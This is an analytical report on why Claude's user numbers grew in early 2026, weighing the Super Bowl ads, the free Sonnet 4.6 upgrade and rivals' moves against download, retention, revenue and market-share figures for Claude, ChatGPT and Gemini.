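The 225,000 downloads on 17 February were 162,000 above the January level of 63,000. On the day of the Super Bowl, downloads were already about 107,000 above that level. If the commercials and everything else up to that day caused the earlier increase, and their effect then halved every week, as interest in advertising often fades, they would account for about 44,000 of the extra downloads on 17 February. That would leave 118,000 for later events such as the free tools, Sonnet 4.6 and ads in ChatGPT. But if Ariel is right that the commercial's effect kept growing through word of mouth,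 it could explain the whole increase and leave nothing for the upgrade.

Both assumptions fit the published figures exactly. More precise download counts would not show which is right, because the uncertainty is about what would have happened without the upgrade.

### What would separate the causes

Anthropic could have measured the upgrade's effect by staggering the release, for example by giving free users in France the new model and tools on 17 February and free users in Germany the same upgrade a month later. The commercials and the Pentagon dispute would have reached both countries at about the same time. If sign-ups had then risen 30% in France and 20% in Germany, the upgrade's effect would have been about ten percentage points. Some Germans might have signed up after reading about tools they couldn't yet use, but the estimate would still have been much better than anything available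 now.

Anthropic released everything worldwide at once, but some of the competing causes were more local, which allows a weaker version of the same test. The Super Bowl is mainly an American event, and OpenAI at first tested its ads only in the United States. If those two had driven Claude's growth, it should have been fastest there. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that monthly app users grew much faster worldwide than in the United States in the year to May 2026. This suggests that the two American causes were not the main explanation for the whole year's growth. But Claude had more room to grow elsewhere, the dispute was international news, and a yearly figure does not show what caused growth in February.

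Comparing new and existing users would also help. People who already used the free plan in January didn't need a commercial to discover Claude, so if they began returning more often after 17 February, the better model would be a likely reason. Their message counts would be a poor measure because the usage limit caps them.

Anthropic could also have kept a random group of free accounts on Sonnet 4.5 for a few weeks and compared how many people in each group came back. It ran a similar test in April, when it removed Claude Code from Pro for some new signups. The Sonnet comparison would have measured whether the upgrade kept users, but not how many people the announcement attracted, since they couldn't have known which model they would get.

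Rijo reports that Similarweb found six-month retention among new claude.ai users rose from 25% to 45%, and that returning visitors made up 74% of the site's unique visitors in August 2026, up from 62% a year earlier. These figures are consistent with people arriving in February or March and staying because they liked the upgraded free plan. But by August those users had also received memory and Sonnet 5, and some had subscribed, so the figures reflect the product as a whole.

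### Sonnet 5 as a rough comparison

Sonnet 5 replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the free default on 30 June, without a Super Bowl commercial or a quarrel with the Pentagon in the same weeks. Daily visits fell by about 1% in July and another 2% in August, which suggests that a better free model doesn't bring many people to Claude by itself. Daily visits rose by 10% in September, but the return to work and school explains that better than Sonnet 5.5, which arrived only three days before the end of the month.

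This is some of the strongest evidence that a new free default model does not, on its own, produce growth like that of early 2026, but it isn't conclusive. Summer holidays may have hidden a modest gain. Sonnet 5 was also a smaller improvement than Sonnet 4.6 had been, and it came without a package of newly free tools. And some people moved to the phone apps, whose monthly users rose from 103.9 million in May to 157 million in August, by Similarweb's estimates. A free user who switched from the website to the app would have reduced website visits while using Claude as much as before.

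### Free and paying users

Most new users in early 2026 probably joined without paying. Anthropic's paying subscribers grew by a larger percentage than its free users, but from a much smaller base. Ariel's estimates also support this. In January, Claude's apps earned about $4.21 per download after the stores' share. February was heading for roughly $11 million from 5 million downloads, or $2.20 each. Part of that drop was likely to be temporary, because newcomers may subscribe weeks after installing an app.

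The free upgrade does not seem to have stopped people from subscribing, at least in its first weeks. According to Ariel, daily app revenue doubled from $270,000 to a peak of $545,000 in February. The free tools might have limited that growth, since some people no longer needed Pro to make a spreadsheet, or added to it, if trying them for free persuaded others to pay for more use.

The S-1 gives a clearer picture of revenue than of users. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier. The filing's count of large customers includes only organisations and "prosumers" (individuals who use Claude professionally) that each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, which excludes free users and almost all ordinary subscribers. Six weeks after the filing, International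 Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) gave company figures for the users of ChatGPT and Gemini but an outside estimate for Claude, which suggests that the S-1 has no comparable total.

Subscription revenue averaged about $770 million a month in the first nine months of 2026. If everyone had paid $17 a month, the lowest US price for Pro, that would be 45 million subscribers, which is a rough upper limit. Sensor Tower put Claude's monthly users at 245 million in May, so on these figures at least four in five were using it free. The true share is probably higher because many subscribers pay $100 or more for Max, though lower prices in some countries would reduce it.

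Claude's paying users bring in a lot of money for the size of its audience. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026) used app-store data up to December 2025 and found that Claude earned over 40 times as much per user as Gemini. It had about one twenty-fifth of Gemini's users but 61% more mobile revenue. The comparison somewhat overstates Claude's lead, since Google often sells Gemini in bundles with storage. Sina's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026) reports a ranking published in November 2026 that gives Claude 8% of ChatGPT's users and 21.8% of the money. If both percentages are relative to ChatGPT, Claude earned about 2.7 times as much per user. New free users therefore had not turned Claude into a mass-market app that few people pay for.

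Surveys could show who uses only free plans, why they chose an assistant and whether they know which model they are using, which traffic data can't. Little of this information is available for Claude. MediaPost reported in June that more than 60% of American AI users say they use the tools for work, but it gave no sample size or survey date and did not separate free from paying users. Whether users know the model matters here because people who don't know that Sonnet 4.6 replaced Sonnet 4.5 cannot have come to Claude for the new model, though they may have stayed because the answers improved.

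### Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini late in 2026

Claude ended the year as a clear third by number of users. The companies count users differently, with OpenAI reporting weekly ChatGPT users and Google reporting monthly Gemini users. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates for May, which are older but use one method for all three. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

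| Measure | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users reported by the company | – | 1.2 billion a week, November | Over 1 billion a month, August |
| Monthly users in May (Sensor Tower) | 245 million | 1.1 billion | 662 million |
| Share of assistant users in May (Sensor Tower) | 10.3% | 46.4% | 27.7% |
| Share of worldwide chatbot web visits (Similarweb) | 11.7%, October | – | About 25%, autumn |
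| Share of US chatbot web visits, October (Similarweb) | 14.8% | – | 16.5% |
| US internet users who use it weekly, 2026 forecast (EMARKETER) | 5.4% | 30% | 21.8% |

Sensor Tower's shares appear to add up the users of every assistant, so a person who uses two of them counts twice. If so, ChatGPT's share can fall when some of its users also try Claude, even if nobody leaves ChatGPT. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) noted that ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users when its share dropped. Similarweb's visit shares leave out the use of Gemini inside Google Search and Workspace.

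Two June reports on EMARKETER's forecast give different figures for Claude's rivals. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* describes all three percentages as weekly use. MediaPost repeats the 5.4% for Claude but gives 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini, without mentioning weeks. Those higher figures probably measure monthly use. If so, MediaPost compared Claude's weekly users with its rivals' monthly ones, which makes Claude look a little weaker than it was. If Claude had the same ratio of monthly to weekly users as its rivals, its monthly figure would have been about 6.7%. The forecast also covers the whole year but was published before Claude's growth in the second half.

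Claude's share of US web visits in October was much closer to Gemini's than you would expect from the forecast. Both can be accurate, because a few people who open Claude many times a day can produce as many visits as a large number of occasional users.

Google was a larger threat to OpenAI than Anthropic was in the months around the upgrade. According to Similarweb, ChatGPT's share of chatbot web visits fell from about 76% to 53% between June 2025 and May 2026. Claude gained about 7 percentage points, less than a third of that loss, and Gemini gained most of the rest. Nolan (2026) was already reporting a decline on 5 February, in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, before any of that month's changes to Claude's free plan. ChatGPT's total visits stayed roughly flat, and its weekly users grew by about 300 million during 2026, more than the whole monthly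 audience that Sensor Tower estimated for Claude in May.
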